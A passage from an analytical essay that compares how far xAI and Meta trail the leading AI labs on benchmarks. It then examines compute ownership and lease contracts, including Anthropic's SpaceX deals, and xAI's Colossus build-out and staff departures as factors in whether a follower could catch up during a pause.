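Later results suggest that the August index made xAI look closer to the leaders than it was. In August, Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", Axios reported. It came out on 21 September, and the next day Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on the index, according to a list of announcements by Artificial Analysis. On version 5 of the index, Grok 4.7 has 35 points, the highest of any xAI model listed in Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*, but just over half of Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Part of that gap is because Fable 5.2 is newer, and part may be because harder tests separate the top models more. The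 gap is still much larger than one would expect if xAI were only two months behind.

### Changes in rank

Company rankings changed even faster than scores. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic first and OpenAI second on version 4.2, followed by Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI, and Google in seventh place. Less than eight weeks later, a headline from Artificial Analysis (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on version 5. By mid-November Anthropic was first again and OpenAI second.

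Google can't have gone from seventh-best to best at AI research in eight weeks. It must have been training Gemini 4 while its older models fell in the rankings. A company's public rank depends heavily on how recently it released a model, so Meta's third place in September doesn't prove that it had overtaken Google.

A model rarely holds the top position for long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. A second-tier developer that is two months behind could take first place with one well-timed release and lose it within weeks.

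### How much the scores can be trusted

A developer can raise its scores by tuning a model to well-known tests. In 2025, Meta's handling of Llama 4 raised suspicions that it had done this. Private tests guard against such tuning because developers don't have the questions or the answers. Artificial Analysis doubled their weight to 40% in version 4.2 of its index and raised it to 45% in version 4.3.

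Meta and xAI did well on private tests. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came fourth on a test of long office projects, behind two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 66.7% on 657 tasks using business software, just below GPT-6 Astra's 68.5%. Tuning to public tests therefore can't explain most of the two companies' progress. Such tuning may matter more for Amazon's Ergo, which is open-weight, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers tune open-weight models to benchmarks more aggressively.

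A more serious problem is that a high average can hide uneven abilities. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 came sixth in blind comparisons by human users but ranked near the middle in agentic coding, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that it scored 69 on a combined coding index that month, against 76 for Grok 4.5 and 80 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Coding matters more than most skills here, because a developer can use a model that codes well to speed up its own research.

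Models can also improve on a test without knowing more. One test in the index asks factual questions and penalises wrong answers, so a model can raise its score by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Muse Spark 1.2 raised its score from 18 to 22 this way, while the share of questions it got right fell from 41% to 38%. By contrast, Grok 4.5 answered 52% correctly, up from Grok 4.3's 35%, but its hallucination rate rose from 25% to 54%.

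On some narrow tests, second-tier developers' models outscore some of the leaders' models. *DAYJOB*, by Surge AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers, tested models on realistic work for tax advisers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best, producing acceptable work in 10.8% of attempts. Muse Wonder scored 6% and Grok 4.7 scored 5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 4.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 3.2%. All of them failed at least 89% of the time, so small differences between them mean little.

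The field looks even closer when judged by human preferences. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for AI research, reports that in March 2026 xAI's best model was rated 1,495 and Anthropic's 1,503 on a leaderboard where people vote between two anonymous answers. Under the chess-style formula behind these ratings, an eight-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. But any good model can easily answer most people's everyday questions, so a near-tie on them is weak evidence that xAI could build a model that does things no earlier model could.

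The length of task that a model can finish is closer to what matters in a slowdown. The research organisation METR measures this as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of this length. If that still held in August 2026, Claude Fable 5 could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as Grok 4.6 could, based on the 6.3 points between them, and about 2.8 times as long as Muse Spark 1.2 could.

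Public scores may understate the lag, partly because they leave out the leading labs' unreleased models. The ECI may also underrate Claude, as one forum commenter suggested. A set of strengths typical of Claude models is the second strongest pattern in Epoch's benchmark data, after general capability, and a single overall score can't fully capture it.

Another commenter gave a reason to think the opposite, at least for Meta. The Muse Spark models were probably small, so their scores may reflect their size more than their developers' skill. A larger model by the same team might do much better. Muse Wonder offers some support for this. It beat Muse Spark 1.3 by eight points on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, but finished 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

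### What the lag means for catching up

The worked example in the previous section assumed that a follower was four months behind the best public model and moved at 0.8 of the frontier's pace. ECI scores allow a rough check of both numbers for xAI. Its lag in August was about seven months. The estimate of its pace depends on which model is the starting point. From Grok 3 in April 2025 to Grok 4.6, xAI gained about 1.06 points a month, or 0.9 of the frontier's pace. Starting from Grok 4, three months later, the estimate is only 0.6 of the frontier's pace, because Grok 4 was unusually close to the frontier.

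Suppose again that the leading labs stop completely with three months of unreleased progress. On the ECI figures, xAI would have ten months of progress to make up, which would take about 11 months at the faster pace (10 ÷ 0.9) and about 17 months at the slower one. With the two-month lag from the August Artificial Analysis index, it would have five months of progress to make up, which would take about six to eight months.

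The first premise, that at least one second-tier developer is only months behind, therefore holds for both xAI and Meta on any of these measures. But a company that needs a year or more to reach the point where the leaders stopped would do little to undermine a one-year pause. These estimates also assume that the company keeps up its recent pace even without newer models from the leading labs to learn from.

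## Who owns and controls the computing power

A company the size of Meta or Amazon can assemble far more compute than it takes to train one model on the scale of today's best. A shortage of compute could still hold the second-tier developers back, because a lab also needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, some of it from companies that might overtake them, namely Microsoft, Amazon and xAI's parent company, SpaceX.

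### Owning, renting and using chips

A company that owns chips isn't always free to use them, because a customer who leases them decides what runs on them until the lease ends. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but about half of the compute it uses for machine learning goes to its cloud business.

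A developer can also hold a contract for chips that nobody has installed yet. By October 2026 Anthropic had contracted for 15 gigawatts of compute, but only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of this was at specific sites, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while signing leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not started by 30 June.

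A company may not be able to use all its installed chips together on one training run. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had delays passing data between its Colossus 1 data centre and its other sites, and Colossus 1 contained a mixture of chip types. Such problems matter much less for running finished models for customers.

### How much each developer has

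Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a newer chip with twice its peak speed counts as two. These are Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025, which it describes as tentative:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Rented for OpenAI's research, training and customers |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
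| Google | about 5 million | Owned by Google; Google DeepMind probably used less than half |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | Owned by Meta; its AI lab shared them with advertising and social feeds |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly in its own Colossus data centres |

Meta used about half of its chips for AI work, according to outside estimates from mid-2025. If that was still true in December, Meta Superintelligence Labs had about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of OpenAI's total. The real figure could be higher, because Meta was shifting chips towards the lab and had begun renting more from Google, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. It could be lower, because some of the chips Meta had bought may not have been running yet.

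Epoch has no estimate of the computing power available to the model-building teams at Microsoft and Amazon. Both companies own huge numbers of chips, but they rent many of them to customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

xAI's position changed a lot in 2026. It gave up the use of Colossus 1 but planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. In November Epoch AI described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre. Size records don't last long, though. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so it more than triples each year.

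SpaceX's AI business spent $16.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its revenue of $7.56 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). At that rate, it would spend about $66 billion in a year. The other three companies spend more. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion, while Microsoft had just spent $37.5 billion in one quarter. But these totals include much besides AI research, such as Amazon's warehouses and the data centres that Microsoft builds for cloud customers.

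In July, Meta was also in talks to lease computing power to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*. Such a deal would bring Meta more money but leave its own researchers with fewer chips.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have under contract

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing describe its largest supply contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft from the early November version of the filing. Most of the other terms below come from a Reuters report on a September draft, which KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. The SpaceX terms come from the October filing.

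| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion in equipment leases | long-term | Only after a default |
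| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic also expects its deal with the chipmaker AMD to exceed $20 billion. By 10 November, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expects to pay $70.7 billion of this in the year after September 2026 and about half of the total after 2030.

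Some of this capacity may never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that in an earlier version of the filing, about $213.8 billion of the commitments either could be terminated or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a building. A deal with the cloud company Lambda would shrink by $34.9 billion if Lambda failed to secure a lease on its site. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027, so a slowdown in early 2027 would affect these projects before most were finished.

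OpenAI's largest known commitment is to Microsoft, whose Azure cloud it said in late 2025 it would spend $250 billion on. Soon afterwards, Microsoft reported $625 billion in cloud orders, of which 45%, or about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips and has rented capacity from Google since the summer of 2025. Oracle is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre plan.

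Microsoft and Amazon have sold years of access to their own chips to the labs they would have to overtake. They could give their own researchers a bigger share of new chips, but Anthropic's contracts don't appear to let them take back capacity just because Anthropic has slowed down. Lenders put up roughly $35 billion to buy the systems covered by one group of Broadcom's leases, and Broadcom agreed to support much of that debt if Anthropic stops paying, according to Epoch AI. A new tenant would need software that runs on the systems' Google-designed chips, called TPUs.

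### The SpaceX contracts

SpaceX's deal with Anthropic has grown quickly. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that two weeks later SpaceX disclosed a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all. By June, the deal covered about 325,000 chips across both Colossus sites.

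Those terms are now out of date. Anthropic's October filing puts the price at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). The filing describes two agreements. Either side can give notice on one from January 2027 and on the other from March 2027.

Google signed its own contract with SpaceX on 5 June. It pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips and the accompanying processors and memory, according to Huxiu's *合计700亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on SpaceX's filings. If SpaceX still hadn't supplied the chips a month after the end-of-September deadline, Google could leave or pay less for fewer chips.

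| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion | $920 million |
| Possible total | about $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion | about $30 billion |
| First date for notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 | after 31 December 2026 |
| Earliest exit | about November 2026 | about April and the end of May 2027 | about the end of March 2027 |

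Google pays about $8,400 per chip a month ($11.50 an hour), compared with about $3,800 ($5.30 an hour) under Anthropic's June terms. Google may be getting newer, faster chips, since some of the chips in Colossus 1 are older. At Anthropic's June price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 chips, or about 370,000 at Google's price.

The companies renting computing power don't seem eager to stop. Kowalski reported on 28 November 2026 that, according to Musk, Google wanted more capacity from SpaceX (*Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

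SpaceX has come to depend on income from renting out computing capacity. In the third quarter, a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided $5.03 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion in revenue. SpaceX told regulators in June that if the Anthropic agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or to its own models.

### What a tenant would do with its chips

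If Anthropic stopped training new models for a year, it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments, so leaving the chips idle would waste a lot of money.

Anthropic would most likely use any chips freed by a pause to serve customers. It already runs Claude on Colossus. Techopedia reports that in May its co-founder Tom Brown wrote that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" within days. That month Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the supply of compute. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, even though it cost significantly more than similar capacity under long contracts. A company willing to pay that much could probably find customers for the freed chips. In that case, the pause would give the second-tier developers no extra compute.

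Anthropic might instead give up its most expensive capacity. It says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term compute as that becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors assumes Anthropic would end its SpaceX agreements first, because they are costly and it can end them on 90 days' notice. A pause in training would free other chips, which could lead Anthropic to end the agreements sooner. The capacity would then return to SpaceX, xAI's parent company, so a slowdown at Anthropic could give a rival more compute.

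Anthropic could also sublet its computing power if its contracts allowed it. A lab that had paused over safety concerns would have good reason not to rent to Meta or xAI, but renting to anyone else could still help those two companies a little, because the new tenant would no longer be competing with them for other chips.

Google owns most of its chips, so it wouldn't return them to another company if Google DeepMind slowed down. But it could let its cloud customers, which already include Meta, rent the chips that DeepMind no longer needed. An agreement that limited only Google's own training runs wouldn't prevent this.

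### What one frontier model takes

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The time a run of that size takes depends on how many chips share the work:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved)

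An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, but large training runs achieve only part of this because chips spend time waiting for data. Assuming 40% efficiency, 100,000 H100s would take about 29 days to do 10²⁶ FLOP, and the 600,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had at the end of 2025 would take about five. In practice xAI would use only some of them, because spreading a run over more chips increases the time lost to communication between them.

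The cost is also small by these companies' standards. The run would take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $370 million at the $5.30 per chip-hour that Anthropic paid SpaceX under the June terms. That is less than 4% of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

But the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP is for Anthropic's methods. A company with less efficient methods would need more compute to build an equally capable model. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, as in the example from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a follower whose methods were a year behind would need 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match a model that took Anthropic 10²⁶. That would take 87 days on 100,000 H100s.

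Getting ahead by compute alone would be much harder. In that example, a normal year's progress equals a ninefold increase in compute, so to go a year beyond the model without improving its methods, the follower would need 9 × (3 × 10²⁶) = 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would take more than two years on 100,000 H100s, but only about eight weeks on 1.4 million H100-equivalents, the planned size of Colossus 2, if they could all work on the run at the same efficiency. A very large data centre could therefore make up for some weakness in research, but only if its chips worked together efficiently on a single run.

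### How soon an owner could use the chips

SpaceX has the clearest right to take chips back from a leading lab. Musk said SpaceX wanted a short lease with Anthropic partly because it might need the computing power itself, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

If SpaceX gave notice under the first Anthropic agreement in late January 2027, it would get the chips covered by that agreement back in late April. A month of pretraining would then end in late May. xAI released Grok 4.5 about six weeks after Musk disclosed its base model, so a similar period for reinforcement learning and testing would put the new model's release in early July. This schedule assumes that xAI had already settled on a design, that the chips worked together and that nothing went wrong.

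xAI doesn't need to wait for these chips to start a new model. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's May filing, which said that xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while SpaceX rented some of its capacity to others. During a slowdown, xAI could start a run there straight away and use the returned chips later for experiments or customers.

Taking the chips back from Anthropic would lose SpaceX about $37 billion a year in rent at the full rate. In the third quarter, SpaceX's AI business spent $8.9 billion more on capital projects than it took in as revenue, and without its largest customer the gap would have been $13.9 billion. SpaceX could afford this for a while, since its *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, but it might still prefer to rent the chips to another customer.

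Cancelling the SpaceX agreements would also hurt Anthropic. They could end in spring 2027, before much of Anthropic's long-term capacity is ready. If Anthropic were still training at a reduced pace, it would have to give less computing power to research, customers or both. This would slow the leaders further just as xAI gained chips.

### Why one run's worth of compute isn't enough

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That would pay for about 135 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at $370 million each. OpenAI needs so much because it uses most of its compute for things other than such runs.

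One of these is running experiments. Researchers test new methods on small models first, then try the most promising ones on larger models, because some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one. Suppose a lab tests 300 ideas, each with 1% of the compute of a full run, and then tests the best 20 with 25% each. The small tests use as much compute as three full runs and the larger tests as much as five, so the lab uses eight full runs' worth of compute before it starts training the model it will release.

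AI that writes code can speed up AI development, but developers still need chips. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at leading companies about 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%. One reason for the difference is that finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as engineering. The essay attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, so a follower with enough chips for one large training run but few for experiments would struggle to keep improving.

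Serving customers also requires chips. At 160 billion operations per token, a model like Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 could process about 625 trillion tokens with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a popular model can process that many. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second.

A developer with fewer customers can put a larger share of its chips into research. That may help xAI and Meta, whose models earn much less than Claude or ChatGPT. Meta can pay for its chips from advertising, while xAI relies heavily on rent paid by Anthropic and Google. Both have enough compute to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and run many experiments, so the second premise probably holds for them if their largest sites work well for training. Microsoft and Amazon could also afford this, but it is much less clear how many chips they would take from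 paying customers to give to their own researchers.

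## xAI's Colossus and whether fast construction yields frontier models

xAI offers the clearest test of whether a company with enough chips can lead in AI. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, it had a little over 200,000 chips and was less than two months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By the end of the year it had the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s, but by late April 2026 its lag had grown to seven months. The leading labs were adding chips too. Still, a shortage of hardware is a poor explanation for a company falling behind while its own supply more than doubled.

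### Building Colossus

xAI built its first large cluster, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. According to Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, the company has long stressed that the work took only 122 days, which beat both its own estimates and the industry average. Colossus opened with 100,000 H100s, and xAI says it doubled that number in another 92 days. The site, now Colossus 1, had about 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power by mid-2026, according to Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*.

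xAI saved most of its time on the building and the power supply. Instead of clearing land, it moved into an empty factory where Electrolux had made kitchen appliances. The local grid couldn't supply such a large cluster at first, so xAI put gas turbines beside the building and generated its own electricity. At Colossus 1's ratio of about 1.36 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips need 136 megawatts. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that supplies the region, approved 150 megawatts for the site only in November 2024, months after the chips had started work.

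Waiting for the grid would have cost far more than the gas. Alderson estimates that fuel for 300 megawatts costs about $90 million a year, compared with $160 million for grid electricity. One month's rent from Anthropic, at the original rate of $1.25 billion, would pay for almost 14 years of gas.

xAI installed dozens of gas turbines, and civil rights groups protested that they worsened air pollution in a predominantly Black neighbourhood nearby, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble*. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. xAI treated its turbines as temporary equipment and at first ran them without air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them in aerial photographs in spring 2025, and that July the county health department granted a permit for 15.

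In March 2025 xAI bought a warehouse elsewhere in Memphis for Colossus 2, and it later put turbines for the site just across the state line in Mississippi. It has since added a third site. *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026) reports that SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of rated computing capacity at the end of June 2026 and expected more than 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to chips, 1.4 gigawatts would power about a million chips, but the real number is probably lower because newer chips draw more electricity. By the end of June, SpaceX had promised about 435,000 chips to Anthropic and Google.

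Musk told investors in August that building data centres was a "trivial problem" for rocket engineers. His tentative target was 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027, or close to 15 allowing for delays. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months. Even at that rate, SpaceX would reach only about eight gigawatts by the end of 2027.

### Why Colossus 1 was hard to train on

To train one model on many chips, engineers usually give each group of chips its own share of the text. Each group calculates how it would adjust the parameters. The groups then exchange and average their results, and all of them apply the same adjustment before the next step begins. The time for one step is roughly:

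step time = calculation time of the slowest chips + time to exchange results

xAI had planned to train its most advanced models on Colossus 1 and two other sites more than ten miles away, Ludlow reports, and it ran into trouble with both parts of this sum.

Colossus 1 contains Hopper chips (the H100's generation), newer Blackwell chips and some older ones, while the other two sites use mostly Blackwell. If a cluster has 100,000 new chips and 100,000 old ones that are half as fast, and each chip gets the same amount of text, the new chips finish early and wait, so the cluster does no more work than the new chips could alone. Engineers can give the slower chips less text, but then they have to keep rebalancing the work as chips fail or the mix changes. Fast construction probably contributed to the problem, because xAI expanded the site in stages and filled it with whatever chips it could get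 at the time.

The links between the sites were also slow, and Colossus 1's network equipment was ageing. The amount of data causes more delay than the distance, since a signal crosses ten miles of optical fibre in less than a tenth of a millisecond. A model with 1.5 trillion parameters, the size of Grok 4.5's base model, produces about three terabytes of adjustments at each training step, at two bytes per parameter. If the calculation takes 10 seconds and the link carries ten terabits a second, exchanging the adjustments adds 2.4 seconds, and the chips are idle for about a fifth of the time. At one terabit a second, the exchange takes 24 seconds and the chips are idle for 70% of the time. These speeds are only illustrative, and engineers can avoid some of the delay by sending results while the calculation continues.

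Other companies have overcome such problems. Google, for example, said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. xAI's difficulty therefore came as much from its network and software as from any basic limit on joining sites together.

SpaceX decided that Colossus 1 would be worth more to other companies and rented the whole site to Anthropic in May 2026. Constantin writes that SpaceX did this because it couldn't make the site work for Grok, not because it had spare chips. But it probably did have some, since demand for Grok was falling. Downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Particle.news' *Musk's Grok Slumps While SpaceX Supplies Compute to Anthropic*.

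### The people who left

All eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by about March 2026, when he said he was rebuilding the company "from the foundations up". Executives from SpaceX and Tesla assessed the remaining staff and dismissed those who fell short, according to the newsletter The Signal.

More than 50 researchers and engineers left xAI in the months after SpaceX bought it in February. Free Malaysia Today reports that the departures affected the teams for coding, voice and the infrastructure behind new frontier models. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the core pretraining group had shrunk to a handful of people, according to a summary by AI Directory. At least 11 of those who left joined Meta, and at least seven joined Thinking Machines Lab, the startup founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati.

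People close to xAI blamed the departures on intense demands and tight deadlines, and one told The Information that unrealistic timelines had led staff to cut corners on Grok. Some employees may also have found it easier to leave because SpaceX let them sell some of their shares before its stock market listing.

Losing the pretraining group was especially serious. A few people can start a large training run, but it takes experience to choose the mix of data, predict how a design will behave at full size and rescue an unstable run. Deadlines also suit construction better than research. A builder knows what a finished data centre looks like and can add crews to finish it sooner, whereas researchers don't know in advance which ideas will work.

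### Cursor and the recovery

xAI was particularly weak at coding. Some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, and some of xAI's own staff were using Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). In April 2026 SpaceX disclosed that it was working closely with Cursor and might buy it for $60 billion. The main reason was that xAI couldn't catch up in coding by itself, argues Peers, in *What SpaceX's Cursor Deal Says About xAI*.

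Cursor makes a program for writing code with help from AI models. The company gave xAI experienced staff, paying customers and records of how programmers work. The two companies introduced Grok 4.5 on 8 July, when Peers still described Cursor as a "soon-to-be subsidiary".

xAI's results then improved quickly. On nearly identical versions of the Artificial Analysis index, its score rose from 38 for Grok 4.3, released in April, to 61 for Grok 4.6 in August, though Epoch's index still put it about seven months behind. The Signal notes that Grok 4.6 came only five months after the last founders had gone, when most of the industry had treated the lab as finished.

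Compute explains part of the improvement. IANS reports that Grok 4.5's base model had about three times as many parameters as the model then running Grok on X. With the same design and amount of training text, tripling the parameters roughly triples the compute needed for training. xAI had that compute, and Axios reports that it trained Grok 4.5 on the same capacity it was leasing to Anthropic and Google. But the data from Cursor and the reinforcement learning after pretraining also helped, and no published test separates these effects.

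Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that xAI had rebuilt its pretraining team, because xAI finished the base model by late May and people who later left may have done much of the work. Grok 4.7 is better evidence. It came out on 21 September with a new, larger base model, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). In the company's own tests, it scored 38% on terminal tasks that take hours, up from 20% for Grok 4.6, though Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 58%. It beat Fable 5.1 on electrical engineering, 64% to 56%. The staff who remained at xAI or had joined since could evidently still train a large model that improved on the last one.

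### Grok 4.7, Grok 4.8 and the wait for Grok 5

After September the releases stopped for a while. Musk often forecasts what xAI will do next, so his statements can be compared with what happened:

| When Musk spoke | What he forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | xAI had not released it by early December 2026 |
| 28 June 2026 | A new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year | Releases in July, August and September, then none in October or November |
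| August 2026 | Grok 4.7 would exceed all current models | On 14 September Musk put it roughly level with Claude Opus 5 |
| Mid-September 2026 | Grok 4.8 would finish training that week | It had entered reinforcement learning by 10 November and was in beta testing in early December |
| 10 November 2026 | Grok 5 should beat Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months | Due by about February 2027 |

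The September forecasts come from IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese report on Musk's posts. In them he also said that Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that by November he had conceded that Grok 4.8 would not beat Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece.

Software caused some of the delay. xAI used to rely on JAX, Google's toolkit for training models, and SGLang, an open-source program for running them, but replaced both with its own systems in C and C++. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that Musk gave this rewrite as one reason Grok 4.8 took longer. 新智元 reports that the work took six to eight months, with help from engineers who had written software for Starlink satellites and the Starship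 rocket. The new software might let xAI get more from each chip, in which case SpaceX's engineers would have improved xAI's training as well as its buildings. But Grok 4.8, the first model to use it, wasn't yet widely available to test.

A shortage of chips can't easily explain why Grok 5 is so late. Musk said in November 2025 that it would have six trillion parameters, and in April 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models, including one with six trillion and one with ten trillion. xAI hasn't said how many of these parameters are active for each token. If 3% are, as in Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, the six-trillion model has 180 billion active parameters and needs about 1.1 trillion operations per token in training. Training it on 100 trillion tokens would then take 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could complete in about a month at 40% efficiency. Even if 10% were active, they would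 need only three and a half months, and Colossus 2 has much more computing power than 100,000 H100s. xAI may have tried and failed to train the model, or it may have waited for the new software or for better data. In August Musk said that the company planned to train Grok 5 on everything SpaceX had recorded in 25 years, to make it the world's best AI engineer.

### From training cluster to rental business

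When SpaceX disclosed the Anthropic lease in May, Musk wrote of xAI's effort to compete, "I will never give up. Never." The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX also discussed leasing capacity to Microsoft over the summer, and that Musk embraced the leasing business after some reluctance.

Musk was much less confident in private. In August he told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to a report in The Information cited by Gizmodo. That month he also renamed an internal engineering chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", the New York Times reported on 23 November. He therefore chose that name before Grok 4.7 and the autumn delays. He may have meant it partly as a goad, since Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, says the change was brief.

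Musk told staff that "the only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks", according to *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026). (A GPU is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) He added that a company that couldn't pay for its chips would go bankrupt or end up renting out computers. He has asked engineers to justify their use of expensive chips.

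By that measure, Grok has to compete with SpaceX's own tenants. Under the terms agreed in May, Anthropic paid about $3,800 a month for each chip. Grok 4.7 costs $6 per million output tokens, so, ignoring input revenue, a chip would have to sell about 630 million output tokens a month to earn as much. That is roughly 240 tokens a second. An efficient system that serves many users at once can produce tokens faster than that, so finding enough customers is harder. Particle.news cites a survey in which only 0.174% of respondents paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, and another source's estimate that about 7% of companies used it.

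Most of SpaceX's AI revenue now comes from rent. That revenue almost tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Anthropic's payments made up about two-thirds of the third-quarter total. SpaceX also narrowed its research. In September it closed its AI companions project, disbanded the team behind Grok's image and video tools and moved engineers from Digital Optimus, a project to build AI workers, to Grok's core abilities. SpaceX seems to be concentrating on its main model rather than abandoning it. It plans to spend $74 billion on new data centres in Texas and Arizona, which could serve either tenants or Grok.

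### Did compute buy xAI a way back?

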